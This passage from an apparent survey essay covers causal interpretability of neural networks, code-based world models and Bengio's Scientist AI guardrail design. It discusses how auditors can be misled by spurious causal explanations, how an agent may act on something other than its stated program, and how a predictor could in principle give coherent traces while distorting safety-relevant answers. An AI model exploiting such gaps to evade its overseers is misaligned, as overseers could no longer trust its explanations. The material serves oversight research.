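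Further tests used simulated videos of a single rolling ball. Probes could read the ball's speed from the early layers, but could read its direction reliably only from the point where the network began to separate possible from impossible events. A physics engine would use direction to decide whether a ball's path was possible, but these networks held the two kinds of information in nearly separate parts of the representation. Only 7% to 13% of the part used for judging impossibility overlapped with the part for direction, about as much as expected by chance. This is good evidence against one shared linear code, but the network may still compute the judgement from direction nonlinearly and store the result elsewhere.

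The two abilities did depend on some of the same components. At the depth where both appeared, certain attention heads, which move information between parts of the video, attended mainly to nearby places and moments. Suppressing attention to nearby moments lowered accuracy on the impossible videos from 78.3% to 51.9%, close to guessing. The share of variation in direction that a probe could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.83, and to 0.14 when attention was suppressed in both space and time. Accuracy at recognizing objects in still images changed little.

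The direction of motion was also spread over a surprisingly large part of the network. The researchers trained a probe to read it, removed what the probe had found, and repeated this with new probes until none could read the direction. This took about 40 to 50 rounds, and up to 80 near the output. Pushing the activations along a single probe's direction barely helped, leaving the decoded direction of motion more than 80 degrees from the target, but pushing along all the probes' directions together brought it within half a degree. In language models, by contrast, a single direction in the activations can sometimes control behaviour as complex as refusing a request.

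V-JEPA 2 therefore has no compact "direction" variable, although a probe with enough dimensions can read direction almost perfectly. Joseph and colleagues don't claim that all learned physics models are like this. They cite a transformer trained on numerical simulations of fluids and similar systems, in which researchers could steer physical behaviour with only a few dimensions. The form of the training data and the training objective may determine whether compact variables appear. The LeJEPA theorem gives one set of conditions under which each variable has a simple linear reading, but natural video is unlikely to meet them.

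The study leaves the causal question mostly open. Joseph and colleagues examined the encoders, which turn a video into a representation, but not the part of V-JEPA 2 that predicts what is missing or comes next. They judged their edits by the direction a probe decoded afterward, so the results don't show that the model would have predicted a different path for the ball. The ball in the simulated videos always rolled alone, and they did not investigate collisions or forces, where one object's motion causes another's. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) also moves from probing to editing, but again in an encoder, VideoMAE.

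## When a causal description of a network is justified

A probe or an activation edit usually tests one quantity at a time. An auditor who says that a network predicts ruptures from the pressure and not from the alarm is making a larger claim about how several internal quantities depend on one another. Causal abstraction is the usual standard for such claims, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out its general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The standard requires a simple causal model and a network to agree on ordinary inputs and after matching interventions. Critics have since proved that this requirement is too easy to meet unless researchers limit how they match the model to the network.

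### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose a simple model adds three numbers in two steps:

$$S = a + b, \qquad \text{output} = S + c$$

On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. An interchange intervention runs the model on (1, 2, 3) but gives S the value it had on (4, 5, 6), so the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

To test a network that also adds three numbers, a researcher picks the activations that seem to hold S. The researcher records them while the network processes (4, 5, 6), then pastes them in while it processes (1, 2, 3). The network passes if it outputs 12.

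One pass proves little. Suppose the network really adds b and c first, and the chosen activations hold that sum. The swap then gives 1 + 11, which is also 12. Changing the other input to (4, 5, 7) exposes the mistake:

| What the swapped activations hold | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b, as in the simple model | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
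| The whole total | 15 | 16 |
| a + b, but the network doesn't use it | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the simple model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large networks as aiming for approximate causal abstraction and measuring success by interchange accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also treats it as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is.

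The score needs a baseline, because guessing gets about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task. It also depends on which inputs the researchers draw. If 1,000 random swaps all match, the failure rate among swaps drawn in the same way is probably below 0.3%. The match could still fail in rare cases that the sample missed.

### Finding where a network keeps a variable

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general requirement as

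$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here L is the network, H is the simple model and i is an intervention on the network. τ translates the network's states into states of the simple model, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention, applying it to the simple model and running that model.

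A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own group of units in the network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that takes two pairs of binary digits, compares the digits within each pair, and outputs whether the two comparisons agree. For the first pair, one unit subtracts the second digit from the first, and another subtracts the first from the second, with negative results set to zero. The two units have equal values exactly when the digits match, so together they represent the variable "the first pair matches". Four units in the next layer correspond to no variable.

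Many networks spread a variable across units that also carry other information. Suppose the adding network stores

$$h_1 = S + c, \qquad h_2 = S - c$$

and outputs h₁. On (1, 2, 3) the two activations are 6 and 0, and on (4, 5, 6) they are 15 and 3. Swapping h₁ alone gives an output of 15, and swapping h₂ alone gives 6, so neither unit passes the test. But S is half of h₁ + h₂, and c is half of h₁ − h₂. A researcher can convert the activations into S and c, replace S with 9, leave c at 3 and convert back. The activations become 12 and 6, and the network outputs 12.

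The conversion is an alignment map, a reversible function that turns activations into a new set of numbers, some of which the researcher matches to variables. Researchers usually don't know the right map in advance, so distributed alignment search starts with an arbitrary map and trains it until the swaps produce the outputs that the simple model predicts. This training optimizes the map to make the network pass the test. The researchers then measure interchange accuracy on swaps that they held back from training.

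Besides finding a variable, a reversible map can make an unused variable appear as a cause of the output. Another example from Geiger and colleagues has the same four digits as inputs. One variable, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four digits, and the output copies D₂. A second exact description of this system uses B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = "D₁ and D₂ agree". Changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed means changing D₁ and D₂ together, which changes the output. In this description, the comparison of the first pair is therefore a cause of the answer. Geiger and colleagues use the example to show that one can divide a system into variables in different ways, and they regard the choice of which maps to allow as an open problem.

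### Why unlimited maps prove nothing

Philosophers faced an older form of this problem when they tried to define what it means for a physical system to run a program. Early definitions required only a mapping from physical states to program states. Geiger and colleagues recall that many people concluded from a series of "triviality arguments" that this requirement was too weak. Causal abstraction adds interventions, which should make the requirement much stricter.

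Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that interventions aren't enough if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Their theorem is that any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, with perfect interchange accuracy. It has five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs, as with sentences or digital images.
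2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to follow the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. A single real number can encode a whole pattern of activations, and by the second assumption that pattern identifies the input. The map stores such a code in every one of its new numbers. If one of them is labelled S, anyone who knows the code can work out a + b from it, but they could equally work out b + c.

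After a swap, the number labelled S holds the code for (4, 5, 7) and the others hold the code for (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces this mixture, so whoever builds the map can make it convert the mixture back into any activations that the network doesn't otherwise use. The proof uses activations that make the network output 12. To show that the same network adds b and c first, the proof uses activations that make it output 13. In both cases, the map's builder works out the sum and chooses activations that produce it.

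Most of the assumptions are reasonable for real networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, though they cite evidence that it mostly holds in practice. More importantly, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, which Sutter and colleagues call a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training would find the map or that the map would work on new inputs.

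### What happened with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. One task was like the pairs of digits, but with a list of four numbers in place of each digit. The network had three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, interchange accuracy for the two comparisons fell sharply in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Whether the network seemed to keep the comparisons only in its earlier layers therefore depended on the kind of map. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

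In practice, however, a map of limited size can't make every algorithm fit. One candidate algorithm copied the first list and did all the comparing in its last step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 swaps fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million swaps it fitted no more than 55%. The researchers think the map was too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

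The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. A model is told that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and must name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Of the four models tested, only the two larger ones learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached perfect interchange accuracy on all four before training, when their weights were still random. The untrained models couldn't do the task, so the maps must have supplied the ability to pick the right name.

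The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began. Linear maps came close to that only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

### Why linear maps need a defence

A rotation of 16 activations has only 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to store separate answers for a million swaps. If a rotation scores well, much of its success must therefore come from the network's own activations, which is the argument for allowing only linear maps.

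But the restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. The test will miss any variable stored in another way, much as the early linear probes missed the black and white discs in Othello-GPT. Sutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that some recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly and that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The circle is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a linear map can still swap the whole plane that contains it. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, because linear maps may miss real structure and flexible maps may find structure that isn't there. They lean towards linear maps for the Pythia task, because the scores followed the model's performance, but say they can't justify this intuition formally.

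Linear maps can also produce structure that isn't in the network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates inputs by some feature and one that controls an output.

A toy network shows how. It stores g, which is −1 if a sentence is about a man and +1 if it is about a woman, and s, which is negative if the next verb should be singular and positive if it should be plural. Only s affects the verb. For both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter", s is −1. Now define

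$$p = g, \qquad q = s - 1.5g$$

In the man's sentence, p is −1 and q is 0.5. In the woman's, p is 1. If a researcher replaces the man's p with the woman's, leaves q unchanged and converts back, s becomes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the network chooses "are". The network then appears to use plural verbs for women, although g never affected the verb. This misleading result arises in the same way as the one in the example with D₁ and D₂.

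Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the feature separates the inputs into groups clearly enough relative to the spread within each group. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found a map like this in a Pythia model, consisting of a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear map on just two of the resulting numbers.

That result does little harm, because nobody would seriously propose that a language model uses plural verbs for women. A plausible false explanation is more dangerous. For example, a network that adds two-digit numbers might keep track of whether to carry a 1, as children learn to do and as Claude 3.5 Haiku said it did. If Llama 3.1 8B did this, swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. No carry variable that worked this way could be found using rotations,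 but one could be found using the slightly freer map.

Further tests suggested that the model doesn't use this variable to add. Deleting the two directions that the map had found lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For a real dependence, that of a verb's number (singular or plural) on its subject's, the two directions lined up. The deletion test isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but together the results are strong evidence.

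An auditor of the pressure vessel could make the same mistake. If a network records the alarm but predicts ruptures only from the pressure, a linear map might still make the predicted ruptures change when the auditor swaps the "alarm". The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the network treats the alarm as a cause.

### Many explanations for one small network

Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network was small enough for the researchers to search its possible explanations extensively.

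They first took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' internal steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They then started from the network instead, looking for parts that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85 such circuits, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 further explanations.

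These totals probably overstate the disagreement. If several units carry the same information, two explanations that locate a step in different units may both be partly right. A circuit that can do the task alone may also not be the one the whole network relies on. But an auditor who had tested only one of the two algorithms would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to suspect that the other would score just as well. Graphs in the same Markov equivalence class fit the same observations but can be distinguished by interventions, whereas both algorithms here had already passed a test that uses interventions.

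As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This makes sense because XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives researchers little evidence to tell explanations apart.

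Nobody can exhaustively search a language model for circuits, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might disappear in much bigger models, but say somebody would have to show why.

### Which further tests help

**New inputs.** In the main mango experiment, the same names could appear in the swaps used to train the map and in those used to test it. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate sets of names. The non-linear map then failed on the untrained model but still scored perfectly on the trained one, where the linear map also scored fairly well. This is the best reply to the theorem so far, because a lookup table doesn't help with names it doesn't contain. Geiger and colleagues also argue that researchers should look to generalisation and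 prediction when deciding which maps to allow.

Testing on new inputs doesn't detect parasites, though. The map that linked women to plural verbs also worked on sentences outside its training data. A direction that separates men from women in some sentences will usually do so in others, even if the network doesn't use it to choose verbs.

Researchers could prefer the simplest map that gives a good score, but they have no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who used probes debated the same trade-off without settling it. Researchers could also prefer the simplest algorithm, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation of their networks. They also ask why anyone should reject a completely different algorithm because it has one more node.

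If a network uses certain activations for a task, removing them should make it worse at the task. This test gave evidence against the carry variable in Llama. It can't test a behaviour that the network never shows, such as plural verbs for women, and a component that the network does use may seem unnecessary if another can take over its role.

Méloux and colleagues suggest following the theory of causal abstraction more closely, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give causal reasons for whatever it leaves out. This might eliminate many of the XOR circuits, which ignore most of the network, but it would be very hard to do for a language model.

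**Usefulness.** Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one. When critics said that some swaps worked through normally dormant pathways, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued similarly in 2024 that the resulting explanations could still predict and control the network. That may be enough for somebody who only wants to steer a model, since even a parasite could be a useful control.

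A high score is not enough for an auditor who wants to know what the network will do in an untested situation. The auditor needs to choose between two explanations only if their predictions differ in a situation that matters. The auditor's time is then best spent finding an input on which the predictions differ, such as (4, 5, 7) for the adding network. This requires the auditor to have thought of the rival explanation, and an auditor can't tell from a high score whether one exists.

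### Checking what a node stands for

Auditors could use the same swaps on an explicit causal model whose nodes have no names. If an auditor suspects that V1, V2 and V3 in a learned model are the pressure, the alarm and ruptures, they can write down the known model of the vessel and check whether setting V2 in the learned model has the same effects as setting the alarm in the known one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) warns that exact agreement between two models under matching interventions doesn't necessarily show where the more detailed model represents each variable. To establish that, the auditor also needs an alignment that assigns each variable its own block of nodes.

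Explicit arrows make false matches easier to catch. If the toy language network were a causal model with nodes g and s, it would have no arrow from g to the verb. Swapping g alone could not change the verb, so if the verb did change, the auditor could see that the map had rewritten s. This check is less useful in a dense neural network, where there is nearly always some path from one unit to another.

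The auditor can't ban maps that mix nodes, because some models require them. In the learned model that stored only the sum and difference of pressure and temperature, the auditor has to mix the two nodes to find the pressure. The arrows help somewhat, since both nodes would have arrows to whatever the pressure affects, while g has no arrow to the verb. But if a model's concepts are very different from human ones, the auditor again has to search through complicated maps, and the same objections to flexible maps apply as with a neural network.

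Swaps also only compare the learned model with the auditor's model, so they can't show whether either matches the world. If both models had an arrow from the alarm to the pressure, they could match perfectly and both be wrong. And swaps can't show whether a "diamond in vault" node tracks the diamond or only what people would believe.

To tell these apart, testers have to change something in the world and check how the node responds. They could silence the real alarm and see whether V2 changes while V1 stays the same, or remove the diamond, leave a convincing picture in front of the camera and check the node's value. But the testers have to stage these situations, so, like the people who label the SmartVault's videos, they can't cover tampering that nobody has thought of.

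## Neural networks that write or name their own causal models

Researchers could have a neural network write down causal structure instead of searching the network for it. Some systems use a language model to write a world model as a computer program. Yoshua Bengio proposes a network that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language and can list the statements behind an answer. A person can read the program or the list, but either one explains the system's behaviour only if the system uses it to make predictions.

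### World models written as programs

WorldCoder, which Tang and colleagues presented in 2024, learns a world model as a single Python program. It works in a loop:

1. The agent acts and records each state, action and result.
2. A language model writes one function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward.
3. The system runs both functions on the recorded history.
4. If a prediction doesn't match the record, the language model revises the code.
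5. A planner uses the program to choose further actions, which add to the record.

*Schema* (2026), a paper on a newer system of this kind, reports that an optimistic planning criterion also guides WorldCoder's revisions. Roughly, WorldCoder prefers programs in which the agent can reach its goal, so some of the code may be an optimistic guess until the agent tests it.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, stresses that the language model only writes the code, and that running the code produces the prediction. The readable code therefore determines every prediction, even though a neural network wrote it, and anyone can rerun it to check the result. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), another survey, calls models written as code interpretable and verifiable.

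But a program can fit the recorded history and still be wrong. A program written from the pressure vessel's logs might compute the risk of rupture from the alarm, as the log-fitted predictor did. An engineer could object to that line of code only after finding it.

### Hundreds of rules for one video game

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, argue that searching for one large program becomes too difficult in anything more complex than a simple grid world. Their system instead learns hundreds of small programs, each expressing one rule. One rule might be that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform sets the player's horizontal velocity to −2. A language model proposes rules from short stretches of recorded play, an optimizer gives each rule a weight, and the system drops the rules with the lowest weights. It repeats this when it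 gets new data.

To predict what happens next, the system multiplies the rules' probabilities together, after raising each to the power of its weight θ:

$$P(\text{next}) \propto \prod_i P_i(\text{next})^{\theta_i}$$

Suppose one rule gives a 90% chance of moving left when the player presses left, and another gives a 90% chance of standing still when the player is against a wall. Each splits the remaining 10% evenly between the other two outcomes. If the player presses left against a wall and the rules have equal weight, the model gives moving left and standing still 49% each. If the wall rule has twice the weight, standing still gets 94%. Someone who read only the rule about pressing left would not know what the model predicts here, although software could list the other rules that apply.

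Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on versions with the objects rearranged. It learned from a recording of under 1,000 frames of each original game and then at most 3,000 steps of practice. The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a positive score means the agent collected a key.

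| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World was the only method to collect the key, even though the recording contained no successful attempt. But it lost at Pong by about 12 points, while an agent with no world model won comfortably after 20 million steps. These scores also depend on the planner, so a loss doesn't necessarily mean the rules were wrong.

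The learned programs can run to more than 4,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, reading that much code would take about 11 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how the rules combine. The rules also depend on separate software that turns each frame into a list of labelled objects with positions and velocities. The researchers had to adapt this software by hand for each game, so people supplied most of the names. A robot in an unfamiliar building would have no such list.

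Piriyakulkij and colleagues measured game scores and how accurately the programs predicted the next observation, but not how well a person could find a mistake in the code. Unlike readers of a printed diagram, programmers can search for every line that mentions a skull or run the program on an invented situation. Researchers could test how much this helps by planting a false rule in a working program and asking programmers to find it, as in the test suggested for the pressure vessel.

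### Programs that an agent can ignore

In the PoE-World tests, a planner chose moves by running the learned model. Some newer agents have more freedom in how they choose moves. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (Rodionov, 2026) studied agents that play turn-based games whose rules and goals they have to discover. Each agent was a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could write and run code.

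The text-only agent had to keep a written description of the game, and the other agents also had to maintain a program that simulated it. Some of these got regular prompts to simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules. The most demanding version added tools that replayed every recorded attempt and checked whether the program reproduced each frame exactly. The scores below, out of 100, reflect both how many levels an agent completed and how few actions it needed compared with people.

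| Language model and effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59 | 51 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73 | 70 | 73 | 75 |

The agent with the checking tools came first every time, sometimes only narrowly, and used about two to three times as much computation as the text-only agent. Requiring a program without simplification or checks made both GPT-5.5 agents worse. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text-only agent completed every level and scored 96, compared with 99 for the agent with checks. Rodionov ran each game only once per setting, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public, so their training data may have included the games.

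Rodionov told the agent with checks to use its program for planning, but nothing forced it to. It could write an accurate simulator and then choose its moves on some other basis. The program therefore shows a reader a hypothesis the agent wrote down, which might not be the one it acted on. The text-only agents also played well, so good play is not evidence that an agent is using its program.

Developers could close this gap by making every action pass through the program. The agent's files included a tool that predicts the next frame, takes one action and abandons the plan if the result differs, but the instructions never mentioned it. If the agent hard-coded a visual detail it could not explain, the checking tools would issue a warning. These warnings would help an auditor see where the program may lack a rule or a variable.

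Rodionov notes that a program that passes the checks agrees with recorded events but may still be wrong in situations the agent hasn't met. *Schema* describes how Alice, another system from 2026, uses conflicts in the record to find what its program has missed. Alice looks for revisions that explain new events but fail on earlier ones, which suggests that the program treats two different situations as the same. In the plant, two days that look identical but have different pressures might differ in whether the power was on. This method can help find missing variables, but only if the record contains such a conflict.

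*Schema*'s own system keeps the language model's weights fixed and records what it learns about an environment as changes to a program, so people can inspect each change. The language model still decides when to revise the program, test it or plan with it. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the state of a virtual world in code, and a neural network turns that state into realistic video. People can read the code to see what happens in the world, but somebody would have to check separately that the video matches it.

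### Variables made of sentences

The variable names in these programs are labels, and as Wentworth points out, a program can keep running after a label has stopped being accurate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI, which ties names to variables more closely because each variable is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the pressure in the vessel is above its limit at noon today". LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing the design.

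In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio contrasts this with ordinary probabilistic models, where a node gets its meaning from labelled examples. A network that understands language could handle a statement it has never seen, because it has seen similar words in other statements. This directly addresses Wentworth's best case, the variable that a learning algorithm invents and nobody has named, because in Scientist AI every such variable would come with a sentence describing it.

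Most available text records what people say, which is often false. Scientist AI therefore converts its training data into two kinds of statement. The first kind records who said what. "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward" is true even if the society's claim is false, and a greeting such as "Hello!" can also be recorded as a true statement this way. The second kind states "X" directly, and the system reserves it for direct measurements, the results of computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth it has to infer.

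In the SmartVault, this distinction makes "the diamond is in the vault" and "someone who watched the video said that the diamond is in the vault" separate variables, so the owner can ask about the first. In training, whenever someone claims X, the system must consider the truth of X as a possible explanation for the claim. It therefore has to estimate whether claims are true even on subjects where it has few verified facts.

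### The Predictor and the Explainer

The main component, the Predictor, is a neural network. Given a context x and a statement y, it estimates the probability that y is true:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P(y\mid x,\text{data})$$

The probability on the right is an ideal answer, averaged over a vast set of structural causal models. Each model is weighted by its prior plausibility, which favors simpler models, and by how well it explains the data. The Predictor learns to approximate this average, including for interventions, without having to write out any of the causal models.

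A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes a few further statements that bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how likely they are, and the system averages its answer over the possibilities. It can also return the statements as an explanation trace. For the pressure vessel, where nobody acts on the alarm, traces for two questions might contain these figures:

| Statement | The alarm is quiet | Somebody has silenced the alarm |
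|---|---|---|
| "The pressure is high" | 1.2% | 10% |
| "The vessel will rupture", if the pressure is high | 20% | 20% |
| "The vessel will rupture", if it is not | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Answer: "the vessel will rupture" | 0.33% | 2.09% |

If the first figure in the right-hand column were 1.2%, an auditor would know that the Predictor had wrongly treated silencing the alarm as evidence of low pressure. The auditor could not learn this from the answer of 0.33% alone.

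The answer follows from the other figures by simple arithmetic, so to that extent the trace determines the output. But the neural network supplies those figures without explaining them. An auditor could ask for a trace for the 20%, though that trace would rest on further unexplained figures. The Explainer might also leave out a statement that matters, such as whether operators respond to the alarm, and the auditor couldn't tell from the trace whether the 20% reflects it.

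The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, and then there is no trace. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation and make answers more accurate, and their safety theorem doesn't require it. A developer could insist on traces for important decisions. Comparing the direct answer with the explained one would also be useful, although agreement wouldn't show that the network reached both for the same reasons.

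Research up to 2026 suggests that language models' written reasoning often carries information about how they reach their answers, but can be incomplete or misleading. Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI's traces should be more reliable, because training penalizes inconsistent probabilities. If the Predictor gave the figures in the left-hand column but answered 5% when asked directly, it would incur a penalty. Training should therefore penalize plausible-sounding explanations that don't support their conclusions.

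This would make traces more informative than free-form reasoning, but consistent figures can still come from a computation that the trace doesn't describe. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that a hidden process in its weights could in principle produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They therefore claim only a partial solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

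### Whether the words keep their meaning

Writing a variable as a sentence doesn't guarantee that the network uses the sentence as people do. Suppose the Predictor learns about the statement "the alarm is working" mainly from maintenance reports. Technicians write "working" if the siren sounds when they press a test button, but the button doesn't test the pressure sensor. The variable may then come to represent only whether the siren works, even though its wording hasn't changed.

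Bengio and colleagues accept that wording alone does not fix a statement's meaning, but they expect the wider evidence to do so. A statement has to fit its paraphrases and translations, related measurements, and the claims of people in different places and times. They argue that a variable with an odd private meaning would explain all of this less simply. In the alarm example, it would help to have a record of a day when the siren passed its test but the alarm missed high pressure. Translations of the reports wouldn't help, because they would repeat the technicians' mistake. The argument is weakest where no such record exists, as with tampering that nobody has detected.

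They also assume that facts usually explain what people say better than other claims do. Rain, for example, explains why a diary, a newspaper and a weather forecaster all mention rain. But when everybody shares a mistake, the mistaken belief explains their statements better than the truth does. The network could then attach the words "X is true" to what people believe about X.

An audience member at Bengio's 2025 talk asked which part of the research might prove hardest, and Bengio named this one. He had arguments that the variables' meanings shouldn't drift, but he said he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the variables mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. That test should catch eccentric meanings, but it would be less likely to catch a variable that had come to mean "people would say that X", because ordinary language models also learn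 from what people say.

When the meaning is unclear, Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to be less certain and the surrounding system more cautious. This works only if the network's probabilities reflect the ambiguity. In the maintenance example, the Predictor might still assign a very high probability to the claim that the alarm was working.

### The safety argument

Bengio and colleagues base their main safety argument on how the Predictor is trained, not on anyone reading its traces. They think that AI systems acquire unwanted goals by imitating people and by being rewarded for the effects of their answers. They propose to train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its answers, which they call consequence invariance. The Predictor may still forecast those effects, because the design treats publishing an answer as an intervention.

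Publishing such a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose the alarm is off, and the plant will turn it back on if the forecast risk of rupture is above 1%. Operators respond to a working alarm, which cuts the risk from 2.09% to 0.47%. A forecast of 2.09% would lead the plant to turn on the alarm, making the true risk 0.47%, but a forecast of 0.47% would leave the alarm off and the risk at 2.09%, so no published forecast would be correct. The design leaves the choice in such cases to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit, so that the Predictor has no incentive to favour one outcome.

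Separate code also acts as a guardrail. Before it releases an answer or lets another AI act, it asks the Predictor how much this would increase the chance of a harm that the designers have specified. It blocks anything above a threshold. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, using it would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set limit. The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

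$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C\times R$$

Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

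The proof takes only a few lines, but the theorem doesn't show that R and C are small, which is the difficult part. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this number illustrative and say the theorem doesn't assume independence.

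If the errors are not independent, the share could be vastly larger. One flaw, such as treating every politely worded message as harmless, might cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors had that flaw, the share would be 1%. Flaws that affect many answers seem likely in a neural network, because the same weights produce all of its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if the harmful errors align with the ways Predictors commonly vary.

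They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors, so any increase would have to come from an accidental correlation. This is a reasonable argument that a system would not learn to manipulate people for reward, but it doesn't quantify C. They say nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large, but could not by themselves establish that it is small.

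The argument also assumes that the original data and starting assumptions are not slanted towards harm, and that a guardrail using the ideal probabilities would be safe enough. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or agents built around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

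### Objections from causality and competition

A system that never acts can learn more than correlations, though critics doubt that it can learn what causes what. Its data can include other people's experiments, and the dates of events rule out some arrows. Where the data leave a direction open, the system should ideally spread its probability over the alternatives. In the earlier example of two variables with a correlation of 0.8, three causal models fit equally well. If they started out equally likely, the predicted mean of Y under do(X = 2) would be about 0.53, which none of the three models gives. A trace that put "X causes Y" at 33% would show readers this disagreement, which the average alone would hide.

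Critics also expect systems that run their own experiments to learn faster than Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues reply that separate, audited code could search databases, run simulations or use other tools for the Predictor. This keeps the Predictor's training free of rewards for its effects on the world, but an effective experimenter is itself an agent, and the theorem does not cover its safety.

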